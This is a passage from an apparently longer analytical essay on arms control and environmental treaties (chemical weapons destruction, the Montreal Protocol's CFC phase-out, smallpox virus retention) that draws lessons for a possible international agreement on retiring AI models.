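28,000 × 0.55 = 15,400 tonnes

The ratio between the two stocks stays at 10 to 7 throughout, while the gap shrinks from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600 and then to nothing. Neither country has to disarm first and hope that the other follows. Leaving most of the destruction until late adds some protection, because a country that sees its rival cheating in the fifth year still has most of its own weapons.

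The stages keep owners only roughly in balance, because the percentages apply to Category 1 as a whole. A tonne of mustard counts the same as a tonne of VX, which is far more lethal, so an owner could destroy its mustard first and keep its nerve agents until the end. The stages are also minimums, and any owner may go faster.

The United States destroyed its weapons faster than Russia, which widened the gap between their stockpiles that the schedule was supposed to close. By the end of 2002 the United States had destroyed more than 20% of its stockpile and had at most 22,400 tonnes left, while Russia had barely started on its 40,000. The United States carried on anyway. Its delegation reminded the other members, in a speech published by Scoop, that it had begun destroying its stockpile years before the convention came into force. Neither government seems to have relied on these weapons to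 deter the other after the Cold War, so the balance between them probably mattered less than the negotiators had expected. The convention therefore gives little evidence on whether percentage targets would keep owners in an agreement if they still wanted what they were giving up.

### Russia's stockpile through the four stages

Russia declared 39,967 tonnes of chemicals, a weight that excludes the munitions, according to SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017). Almost all of it was in Category 1, so the total approximates the stock that had to be destroyed in stages.

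| Stage | Tonnes destroyed in total | Original deadline | Revised deadline | When Russia reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | April 2000 | April 2003 (as Russia requested) | 2003 |
| 20% | 7,993 | April 2002 | April 2007 | 2007 |
| 45% | 17,985 | April 2004 | December 2009 | By November 2009 |
| 100% | 39,967 | April 2007 | April 2012 | September 2017 |

Russia missed the first two deadlines before it had destroyed anything. It opened its first plant, at Gorny in the south, in August 2002 and planned to start work there that December, according to Arms Control Today's *Chemical Weapons Destruction Begins at Gorny*. The first 400 tonnes it destroyed were mustard, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys 1 Percent of CW Stockpile*.

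The members extended Russia's deadlines in stages. In October 2003 their annual conference moved the 20% deadline to April 2007. It also extended the 45% and 100% deadlines "in principle" but set no dates, specifying only that they would follow the 20% deadline in that order (OPCW's *Extension of the Intermediate and Final Deadlines*, 2003). Russia therefore had no date for its 45% deadline for more than three years. Disarmament Diplomacy had reported that Russia requested April 2009, but the conference finally set the 45% deadline for 31 December 2009 (OPCW's *Proposal for a Date for the Completion of Phase 3*, 2006).

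Russia met the revised 20% and 45% deadlines, but by moving them so late the conference had made the last one almost impossible. Between the end of 2009 and April 2012, Russia would have had to destroy 55% of its stock in 28 months:

39,967 × 0.55 ÷ 28 × 12 ≈ 9,400 tonnes a year

Russia destroyed about 4,400 tonnes in 2011. By the day of the final deadline it had destroyed about 25,000 tonnes, or 62% of its stockpile, and a year later the newspaper Izvestia said that Russia might need until 2020 to finish (RIA Novosti's *Russia May Delay Chemical Weapons Disposal Until 2020* (2013)). It finished on 27 September 2017, when the last of its seven plants, at Kizner, destroyed the remainder (OPCW (2017)).

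### The deadline that members could not extend

An owner could keep its weapons past the tenth year only if the conference agreed. The owner had to apply by the end of the ninth year, give reasons and submit a detailed plan. Any extension had to be "the minimum necessary" and could not run past the fifteenth year, which ended on 29 April 2012. The permission to keep chemical weapons therefore expired by default, whereas the nuclear-weapon states keep their exception under the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they agree to give it up.

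Five of the six possessor states asked for more time to destroy their chemical weapons. In December 2006, when they had destroyed only 16% of the declared total, the conference gave India until April 2009, Libya until the end of 2010, and Russia and the United States until the last day the convention allowed. South Korea got until the end of 2008. OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006) lists it only as "another State Party". In return for their extensions, Russia and the United States agreed to let delegations from other members visit their destruction plants.

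The United States, one of the two largest owners of chemical weapons, did not expect to meet the new deadline even before the conference set it. In April 2006 its ambassador, Eric Javits, told an informal meeting that the United States was asking for 2012 because the convention allowed no later date, and that the Army projected that destruction would take longer (US State Department's *United States Seeks Extension for Chemical Weapons Destruction*).

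By late 2011 Russia, the United States and Libya were clearly going to miss their destruction deadlines, and the conference had no power to extend them. Members could have amended the convention, but a year earlier they had resolved to avoid anything that might lead to rewriting it. They could also have restricted the late countries' rights under Article XII, but the members of the OPCW's governing council did not think this would work, according to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014).

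Instead, the conference kept the deadline and decided what would happen once the three countries had missed it. The decision of 1 December 2011, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), required them to finish "in the shortest time possible". Each country had to name its own completion date and submit a plan stating how much it would destroy each year. It then had to report to every regular session of the council, while the OPCW's director-general reported separately, based on what the inspectors had seen. The full conference would review progress every year. Delegations would also visit the plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

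Iran called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance", and wanted the decision to use that term, report the matter to the United Nations and set a short time limit. Iran had a good legal case, since under the convention destruction could "in no case" run past the limit, and three countries were about to miss it. The decision does not call them violators and attributes the delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment of these States Parties". But it is hard to see how a penalty would have sped up destruction, and the main danger was that the owners would stop. They continued, and the United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, at Blue Grass in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, about twelve weeks before its promised date of 30 September (Israel National News).

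That was also the last weapon in any declared stockpile. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes since 1997 (OPCW (2023)). NACWC, India's authority for the convention, attributes this total to eight countries. The work had taken 26 years instead of ten. At the end of 2002, more than halfway through the original period, the countries had destroyed 7,169 tonnes, about a tenth of what they had then declared (OPCW). By the end of 2011 they had destroyed 51,505 tonnes, or 72% (OPCW).

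### Telling delay from bad faith

A country that is late in destroying its chemical weapons might lack the means to do so or might not want to. The convention's record has examples of both, and for most late countries it is fairly clear which explanation applies.

Albania, which had declared only 16 tonnes, told the council two days before its deadline of 29 April 2007 that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It finished in July, but it had technically broken the convention because it never formally applied for an extension. In Libya, destruction stopped in February 2011 when a heating unit failed. United Nations sanctions then prevented the country from importing parts, a civil war broke out, and destruction did not resume until April 2013.

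In the United States, the difficulties were partly local. The convention requires countries to give "the highest priority" to public safety and the environment when destroying their weapons, and to follow their national standards on safety and emissions. This is sensible, but it lets domestic regulators delay destruction past an international deadline. Many people who lived near the American depots opposed incineration, and in 1996 Congress told the Army to look for other methods. The last two plants, at Blue Grass and at Pueblo in Colorado, neutralized the chemicals instead. The country had destroyed 90% of its stock by the end of 2011 and took more than eleven years to destroy the rest.

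Russia's reasons are harder to judge. It cited financial, organizational and logistical difficulties, and it was poor in the late 1990s. Other countries paid for part of the work, and the conference acknowledged their "substantial contribution" when it set Russia's final date (OPCW's *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date for Completion* (2006)). But a shortage of money also reflects what a government chooses to spend on. Under the convention, each owner pays for the destruction of its own weapons and for the inspections. By 2009 Russia had allocated $7.18 billion from its federal budget (RIA Novosti (2009)), and the United States expected to spend more than $32 billion. Governments had saved money by scrapping battleships, but keeping chemical weapons was cheaper in the short run than destroying them.

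How an owner treats the inspectors is better evidence of its intentions than how quickly it destroys its weapons. Russia, the United States and Libya declared their stocks, left them under inspection and kept applying for extensions when they were late. They could have seized the weapons and used them, but everyone would have found out quickly, so slow destruction under inspection gave them little military benefit. An owner acting in bad faith would have more reason to leave some weapons off the declaration and destroy the rest on time.

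### What members may keep, and what happened to the plants

The convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity "consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, and protection against chemical weapons. The convention also allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare.

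The rules are much stricter for Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin. A member may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne in total. Countries need small amounts to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. One tonne is about 0.0025% of the stockpile Russia declared in the 1990s. It could still kill a great many people, but it is very little for an army. Inspectors visit the laboratories and small plants that handle these chemicals, and the OPCW planned eleven such inspections for 2007.

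Unlike the exception in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this exception applies to every member on the same terms. Russia and Albania may each keep a tonne, and having had a stockpile in 1997 gives neither an advantage.

Under the convention, members also need not declare or destroy weapons that they buried on their own territory before 1977, as long as these stay buried, or that they dumped at sea before 1985. Recovering them would have been dangerous and expensive. The convention treats weapons made before 1925 as toxic waste.

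Production plants had a shorter grace period than the weapons. Owners had to stop all production immediately, close the plants within 90 days, begin destroying them within a year and finish within ten years. These rules applied to any plant that had made or filled chemical weapons since 1946, apart from very small ones. Early closure mattered because an owner with a working plant could have replaced the weapons it was destroying. An owner could temporarily convert a production plant into a destruction plant, but had to destroy it afterwards.

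The conference could also let an owner convert a plant permanently to peaceful use "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons than an ordinary chemical factory, and inspectors keep visiting it. Governments disagreed about when a conversion was complete. In 2003 Russia claimed to have finished 15 of the 16 conversions members had approved, contradicting a report from OPCW staff the week before. According to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the Russians seemed to consider a conversion complete once the plant could no longer produce weapons.

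### Declared and undeclared stocks

Inspectors have a list of declared weapons that tells them where each store is and how many shells it should hold. They can count, seal and sample the weapons, and watch until every weapon is destroyed. To find undeclared weapons, they would have to search a whole country without a list. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none is known to have done so.

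A report that a country has destroyed 100% of its stock therefore means 100% of what it declared. If a country declares 100 tonnes and hides 10, the inspectors can truthfully confirm complete destruction when the real figure is

100 ÷ 110 ≈ 91%

Declarations can be incomplete, even when they are honest. Albania joined the convention in 1994 but did not report until November 2002 that it had discovered chemical weapons on its territory, which no inspector had found. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new authorities declared munitions that his government had concealed while inspectors were working in the country.

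Syria is the worst case. It joined in September 2013 under pressure from the United States and Russia, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Because it joined after the original ten-year destruction period, the council set its timetable. Ships carried most of the declared chemicals away for destruction abroad. In 2014 an American envoy, Robert Mikulak, complained of "insufficient and late steps" in getting the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and of Syria's refusal to negotiate a plan for destroying its production plants (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Inspectors eventually verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared.

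But the attacks went on. In July 2020, after investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for attacks with sarin and chlorine in 2017, the council concluded that this use proved "by direct implication" that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its weapons and production plants (HSToday). The inspectors had suspected gaps in the declaration for years, but the strongest proof came from people the weapons had injured or killed. Chlorine posed a further problem because it is an ordinary industrial chemical that Syria could lawfully own for purposes such as treating water, and it became a weapon only when someone put it in a bomb.

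The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successor has cooperated with the inspectors, giving them access that the convention had not been able to secure from Assad. In March 2026, more than twelve years after Syria's first declaration, the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (c)* (2026) still described the work needed to "find, declare, and verifiably destroy any remnants" of Assad's program. It acknowledged that the new government would need time to learn what the old one had done.

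Russia may also have kept some chemical weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW congratulated Russia on destroying its stockpile, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, and Russia denied it. If Britain is right, Russia kept a small undeclared supply while carrying out the largest destruction program under the convention, and the inspectors' figure of 39,967 tonnes was still accurate for the declared stockpile.

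An agreement on AI models could adopt the Convention's early halt to production, its equal percentages and its permission that ends unless members extend it. But it would depend even more on honest declarations, because an owner can hide a copied file far more easily than a stockpile of shells.

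## The Montreal Protocol and phase-out dates changed at meetings

The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, is relevant here because its members phase out products on a schedule that they can tighten at their regular meetings. The products are chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

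Governments first agreed to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which, as Finke points out, committed its members to research but set no binding limits. They adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did set binding limits, on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

### A baseline, a freeze and percentage cuts

The protocol limits how much of these chemicals a country may produce and consume each year. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000), published by the UN office that serves the treaty, defines consumption as

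consumption = production + imports − exports

Each country's baseline was its own level in 1986. Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFCs that year, imported 10,000 and exported 30,000. Its consumption baseline would be 80,000 tonnes. (The real calculation weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. The Chemical Weapons Convention had no such weighting.)

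The original terms, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, would have frozen that country's consumption at 80,000 tonnes a year from July 1989, then cut it to 64,000 from July 1993 and finally to 40,000, half the initial limit, from July 1998. The last cut would happen unless two-thirds of the members voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of all members' consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could therefore protect the cut, even if every other member wanted to cancel it.

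The baseline year, 1986, was already over, so no country could raise its baseline by making more CFCs. But unfinished projects caused trouble, as they had at the Washington naval conference. The Soviet Union had planned new CFC plants, and the negotiators allowed a country to add the output of such plants to its baseline, under conditions that kept the exception fairly small. The plants had to be begun or contracted for before 16 September 1987, provided for in the country's laws before 1987, and finished by the end of 1990. The country's consumption also had to stay below 0.5 kg per person.

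### The changes at London and Copenhagen

In June 1990 the members met in London and decided to end CFC production and consumption by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's compendium copy of the decision, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), shows that they also dropped the 20% cut due in 1993. The new schedule was therefore briefly looser than the old one, then much stricter. The members also agreed to another review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the end date forward to 1996.

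| Limit, as a share of the baseline | 1987 terms | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | 1995 | – | 2005 |
| 25% | – | – | 1994 | – |
| 15% | – | 1997 | – | 2007 |
| 0% | – | 2000 | 1996 | 2010 |

The effect is easiest to see by adding up what a rich country could have consumed from the start of 1993 to the end of 2005, counted in years of consumption at the 1986 level:

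1987 terms: 0.5 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 7.5 × 0.5 = 8.25

London: 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.15 = 3.45

Copenhagen: 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5

The parties cut the allowance by more than four-fifths at two meetings in under three years, partly because the scientific evidence had become much stronger. In 1987 researchers were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, but by 1990 they had good evidence that it was chlorine from CFCs and similar chemicals.

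Substitutes for CFCs probably mattered just as much. The large chemical companies that made CFCs also expected to sell the replacements, so they could profit from an earlier end date. The owners of battleships and nuclear weapons had no such reason to welcome an earlier date. The treaty's procedure made quick changes possible, but without substitutes its members might well have used the same meetings to ask for more time.

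### Adjustments that bind everyone

The members made these changes through a procedure called adjustment. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technical and economic options. A member can then propose a new limit or date, which the secretariat must send to all the others at least six months before the meeting. The members must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a qualified majority can adopt the adjustment. It then binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them. A member can leave the whole protocol on a year's notice once it has applied the freeze for four years.

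In 1987 an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all members' consumption. Rich countries used most of the CFCs, so together they could block any adjustment, while poor countries could be outvoted. The Ozone Secretariat's current *Article 2* still requires two-thirds of the votes, but it replaces the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other members. Either group can now block an adjustment, but no single country can.

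The Protocol's members appear to have made all their adjustments by consensus, without ever needing to vote. It is hard to know how much the possibility of a vote helped them agree. A government that expects to lose a vote has a good reason to bargain for better terms, whereas at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's reviews a single government can block the final document by refusing to agree.

An adjustment can change the limits only for chemicals that the protocol already controls. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Copenhagen meeting used both. Its adjustment set an earlier end date for CFCs and bound all members from 22 September 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). But the meeting put its first limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs),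 a milder substitute for CFCs, into an amendment that still needed twenty ratifications to take effect. Ratification is slow, and by the end of July 1993, three years after the London meeting, 65 countries had ratified that meeting's amendment.

The protocol's trade rules encourage countries to ratify. Members must stop trading controlled chemicals with non-members. The same ban applies to a member that hasn't accepted the limits on a particular chemical, but only for that chemical. A country that refused an amendment could therefore lose its foreign suppliers. Every UN member state has since joined the protocol.

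### How CFC inhalers stayed legal after 1996

The Copenhagen meeting also decided how a member could get permission to produce or import a chemical after its end date. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use counts as essential only if it has no acceptable alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Even then, members should allow new production only if users have taken all affordable steps to reduce the amount they need, and existing stocks and recycled supplies are not enough.

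The best-known case is the metered-dose inhaler, a small can that sprays medicine into the lungs. In 1996 hundreds of millions of people with asthma and similar diseases relied on inhalers that used CFCs, and drug companies had no replacement ready, according to APCTT, a UN technology center for Asia and the Pacific. A drug company could not apply to the meeting itself, so its government had to nominate the use at least nine months in advance and say how much CFC was needed. A committee of medical and technical experts assessed the request and reported at least three months before the meeting. A working group of the members then discussed the report, and the full meeting set an amount.

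Substitutes arrived but did not replace the old inhalers by themselves. By 2003 patients in most rich countries could buy a CFC-free inhaler with salbutamol, a common asthma drug, but companies still sold the CFC version. The experts concluded that a new product could not fully displace the old one unless governments also acted at home. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/5* therefore added a condition. From the start of the members' 2005 meeting, a rich country would get no more CFCs for essential uses unless it had submitted a plan naming the date on which it would stop requesting CFCs for salbutamol inhalers. The members later extended a similar condition to developing countries, starting with the 2009 meeting.

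CFC use in inhalers fell from about 10,000 tonnes in the peak year of 1997 to about 300 tonnes in 2013, according to *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, an industry account. For 2015, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/2* approved a request from only one country, China, for 182.61 tonnes, less than 2% of the peak. APCTT expected the last use to stop in 2016, twenty years after the end date for rich countries.

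The temporary exemption for inhalers lasted twenty years because millions of people needed the medicine, but it did end. Governments had to keep justifying it to experts who could see how quickly alternatives were spreading, and eventually they had to name an end date. Most of the replacement inhalers use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 the members adopted an amendment to reduce HFCs too.

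### Extra time and money for developing countries

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and related chemicals per person could delay its cuts by ten years. In practice the gap was 14 years, because the delay was counted from the London schedule, which ended in 2000. Developing countries therefore had until 2010, while rich countries had agreed at Copenhagen to stop in 1996.

These countries also had a later baseline, the average of their consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. For a country of 50 million people, the ceiling would be

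0.3 kg × 50 million = 15,000 tonnes

A poor country's baseline was its annual use in the mid-1990s, so one that used 14,000 tonnes a year could start its cuts from a higher level than one that used 9,000. The negotiators chose those years in 1987, so governments had plenty of time to see that using more would earn them a larger allowance. Poor countries had done little to cause the damage and wanted room to grow, so the agreement allowed some growth. But a baseline set in future years also rewards countries for increasing the use that the treaty is meant to stop.

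Since the London meeting, rich countries have also paid into a fund that covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Members gave it $470.4 million for 2006 to 2008, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. If a developing country can't comply because the money hasn't arrived, it may notify the secretariat, and the other members then can't start the non-compliance procedure against it until a meeting has considered the case. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, required countries that owned chemical weapons to pay for destroying them.

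The delay kept some CFC production legal for fourteen years after the date by which rich countries had agreed to stop. Factories in rich countries could still make limited amounts for developing countries until 2010. In the 1990s smugglers took advantage of the remaining trade, sometimes by labeling new CFCs as recycled ones, which the limits did not cover. In 1997 the members responded with an amendment that required licenses to import and export the chemicals, including used and recycled ones.

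### Old refrigerators and foams

The protocol phased out new supplies of the chemicals it controlled but mostly left alone the products people already owned. Its definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside a manufactured product, so a family could keep its old refrigerator. A mechanic could also refill the refrigerator with recycled CFCs, because the protocol does not count recycled material as production. Governments therefore didn't have to search homes, and owners didn't lose something they had bought lawfully.

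But CFCs in old products eventually leak out. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that products, mostly foams, still held 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008. That is about four years of emissions at the late-1980s peak. Much of the foam is insulation inside walls, and the protocol does not require anyone to remove it.

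The members made an exception for existing equipment in the HCFC phase-out schedule. Developing countries originally had to freeze HCFCs in 2016 and phase them out by 2040, with no cuts in between. In 2007 the members agreed to move faster. According to a 2026 Ozone Secretariat working paper, an average allowance of 2.5% a year will remain in the 2030s for a few purposes, including servicing cooling and fire-fighting equipment that already exists on 1 January 2030. The allowance can be used to service an air conditioner from before that date, but not to fill a newer one.

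### The CFC-11 emissions reported in 2018

After 2010, no country could legally make CFC-11 for foams. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster and faster as old foams released less of it. Montzka and colleagues found that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012.

The reasoning works like a household budget. In the mid-2010s, the atmosphere held very roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11. Each molecule lasts 57.5 years on average, so sunlight should have destroyed about

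5,300,000 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 92,000 tonnes a year

Measurements at stations far from any factory showed that the total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year. New emissions must have made up the difference, about 69,000 tonnes. The researchers' more careful models gave 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 for 2002 to 2012, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

Changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it could also have slowed the decline, and the researchers estimated that these might explain up to half of the apparent increase. They doubted that the winds explained all of it, because the difference in CFC-11 levels between the Northern Hemisphere, where most factories are, and the Southern had grown by 50%. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia,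 which it had not done before 2012. Demolished buildings seemed an unlikely source, because old foam would have had to start leaking much faster almost everywhere at once. The researchers concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

Researchers found the source a year later, using stations much closer to it. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 rose sharply whenever polluted air passed over. The researchers ran weather models to work out where that air had come from, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Annual emissions from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes. That was 40 to 60 percent of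 the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

Air samples can't identify a factory or an industry, so investigators had to go to China to do that. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which published *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, had reported in 2018 that foam makers there were widely using CFC-11 illegally. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, and the protocol's expert panel set up a task force, which published its report, TEAP (2019), in September. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level, but some of the illegal CFC-11 is still in the foam made with it and will leak out over decades.

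This is a better record of detecting undeclared material than the chemical weapons inspectors have, because the atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions, declared or not, and scientists can sample it without permission. But the cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and scientists could not trace the rest of the increase, partly because large regions have no monitoring station nearby.

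An agreement on AI models could let a qualified majority bring retirement dates forward for everyone. Hidden models leave no trace in the atmosphere, so the agreement would need another way to find them.

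## The smallpox virus stocks and a retention period that kept being renewed

Members of the Montreal Protocol let drug companies keep using CFCs in inhalers for about twenty years, and then the exception ended. Since 1999 two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have had temporary permission to keep the smallpox virus, and both still hold the virus.

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1980, WHO's members confirmed that a worldwide vaccination campaign had eradicated the disease. Countries then stopped vaccinating, so many people today have no immunity. The virus, called variola, survived in laboratory freezers.

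### Two laboratories under supervision

By the mid-1980s, all known stocks of the smallpox virus were in two laboratories that work with WHO, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999). One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other collection, which is Russian, is now at a state research center in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk. In 2001 Atlanta had 451 samples from different countries, and the Russian collection had about 50 that Atlanta lacked, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001).

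Scientists may work with the live virus only in the highest-security laboratories at these two sites, and each project needs WHO's permission. International teams inspected both sites between October 1999 and February 2000, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000), and since 2007 WHO has had a mandate to inspect them every two years. It missed that schedule at Koltsovo, where WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years that included the pandemic. Inspectors returned to Koltsovo in November 2025 and visited Atlanta in the spring of 2026, where they found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

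### From a destruction date to a review date

A WHO expert committee first recommended destroying the stocks in 1986. It thought an accidental or terrorist release was a greater danger than losing the virus, according to India Environment Portal's *Executing a killer*. In 1990 a successor committee proposed destruction by the end of 1993, but scientists objected and the deadline passed. The committee then proposed a new deadline of 30 June 1995, but WHO's Executive Board, a smaller group of members that prepares decisions for the full membership, put off discussing it.

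In January 1996 the Board proposed destroying the virus stocks on 30 June 1999. The experts also wanted WHO to keep 500,000 doses of vaccine (United Nations, *Destruction of Smallpox Virus by 1999 Recommended by Executive Board*, 1996). The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all WHO members, adopted the date that May on condition that a later Assembly confirmed it. If no later Assembly did, the laboratories would keep the virus.

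WHO meant to use the three years to build a broader consensus. In 1998 it asked its 191 members for their views, and 79 replied. Of these, 74 supported destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided. The other 112 had not answered. The American and Russian governments' views mattered more than the count, because they ran the laboratories that held the virus and an Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation.

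The experts disagreed more than the countries that replied. In January 1999 five committee members wanted the virus destroyed that June, two wanted it destroyed eventually with a review after five years, and two wanted to keep it. WHO's staff drafted a resolution under which the laboratories would start destroying their stocks by 30 June and finish by the end of the year. In May the Assembly instead let the laboratories keep the stocks for research, but "not later than 2002".

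The Assembly removed this permission's end date before that date arrived. In December 2001 a new advisory committee on smallpox research reported that important work would not be finished in time. It had also identified further research that would need live virus after 2002. A few months earlier, someone had mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and governments had become much more worried about biological weapons. CBS News reported that when the Executive Board debated the question in January 2002, Japan, previously a leading supporter of destruction, backed the United States. China objected, and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, called early destruction "the only fundamental guarantee of the eradication of smallpox", but China was not then on the Board and couldn't block a consensus.

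The World Health Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (May 2002) authorizes "further, temporary, retention" and sets no end date. Under the resolution, members should propose a new date once research results "allow consensus to be reached". The two countries holding the virus could therefore keep it as long as they disagreed with the other members about whether the research was finished.

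| Year | Assembly's decision | Date attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Recommended destruction, if a later Assembly confirmed it | 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Allowed temporary retention for research | Not later than 2002 |
| 2002 | Allowed further temporary retention | None |
| 2007 | Ordered a major review of the research | Review in 2010, discussion in 2011 |
| 2011 | Reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, but set no destruction date | Discussion in 2014 |
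| 2016 | Asked the advisory committee what research still needed live virus | Discussion in 2019 |
| 2019 | Considered extending research by up to five years | None for destruction |
| 2024 | Endorsed continued retention | Review in 2029, or sooner if needed |

The World Health Assembly tightened the rules on smallpox research. Tanne (2005) reported in *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* that in 2005 the Assembly again declined to destroy the stocks and considered letting scientists genetically manipulate fragments of the virus. Lim (2007) reported in *WHA Agrees on "Major Review" of Smallpox Virus Research* that it banned genetic engineering of the virus two years later.

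In 2011 the United States asked for a five-year delay in destroying the stocks. Iran led the countries that wanted them destroyed, and after two days of argument the Assembly agreed on three years (KFF). The 2014 Assembly couldn't agree on a destruction date either.

The 2024 decision is the latest. After the Assembly of May 2026, WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* still listed the next review for 2029, more than 35 years after the first deadline for destruction.

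### Why the research was never finished

Companies can't test a smallpox drug on patients, because there are none. They have to rely on laboratory and animal tests, and the advisory committee argued in 2001 that related viruses were an imperfect substitute for smallpox virus in those tests. Compounds that stopped a related virus did not necessarily stop smallpox. The committee also expected regulators to want evidence from live smallpox virus before they approved a new vaccine.

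By 2018 the committee saw fewer reasons to keep live virus. Most members thought that developing safer vaccines didn't require it, beyond studies that WHO had already approved. The committee was divided on whether new diagnostic tests required it. Most members thought that developing antiviral drugs still did, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). That July the United States had approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. The committee wanted a second drug that worked in a different way, in case the virus became resistant to the first.

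Russia approved another drug, NIOCH-14, in 2022, but it works much like tecovirimat. A third, brincidofovir, had safety problems that could prevent wide use. Doctors who gave tecovirimat to people with mpox, a related disease that spread worldwide from 2022, found resistance in a few patients who needed long treatment. In October 2023 the committee concluded that access to live smallpox virus was still essential and that developing more drugs would take a long time (WHO, *根除天花*, 2024). A year later it also recommended work on mRNA vaccines. It wanted research on rapid diagnostic tests to continue with as little live virus as possible (WHO).

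The resistance was a real reason to look for another drug, and a government preparing for an outbreak would want more than one kind. But the committee's job is to identify research that needs the virus, and each result has led to more such research. In 2001, progress on an animal test for treatments became a reason to extend the work, because scientists then had to refine the test and use it. Approval of the first drug led to a search for a second. None of these steps was unreasonable, but there was no agreed point at which the laboratories would have enough drugs, vaccines and tests to give up the virus.

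The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, complained in 2012 that the number of projects was rising even though a major review had found the program close to its end (People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*). The number did not fall much afterwards. The committee assessed 10 projects in 2018 and 12 in 2023.

The reason for keeping the virus has also widened. The 1999 permission concerned smallpox, but the 2024 one also covers preventing and treating mpox. WHO's members credited the research with helping in the mpox emergencies, and several countries used vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox, though not all of these products necessarily required live smallpox virus. Mpox also infects animals and keeps spreading from them to people, so countries can't expect to eradicate it as they did smallpox, and a permission tied partly to mpox may never become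 unnecessary.

### The case for destroying the stocks

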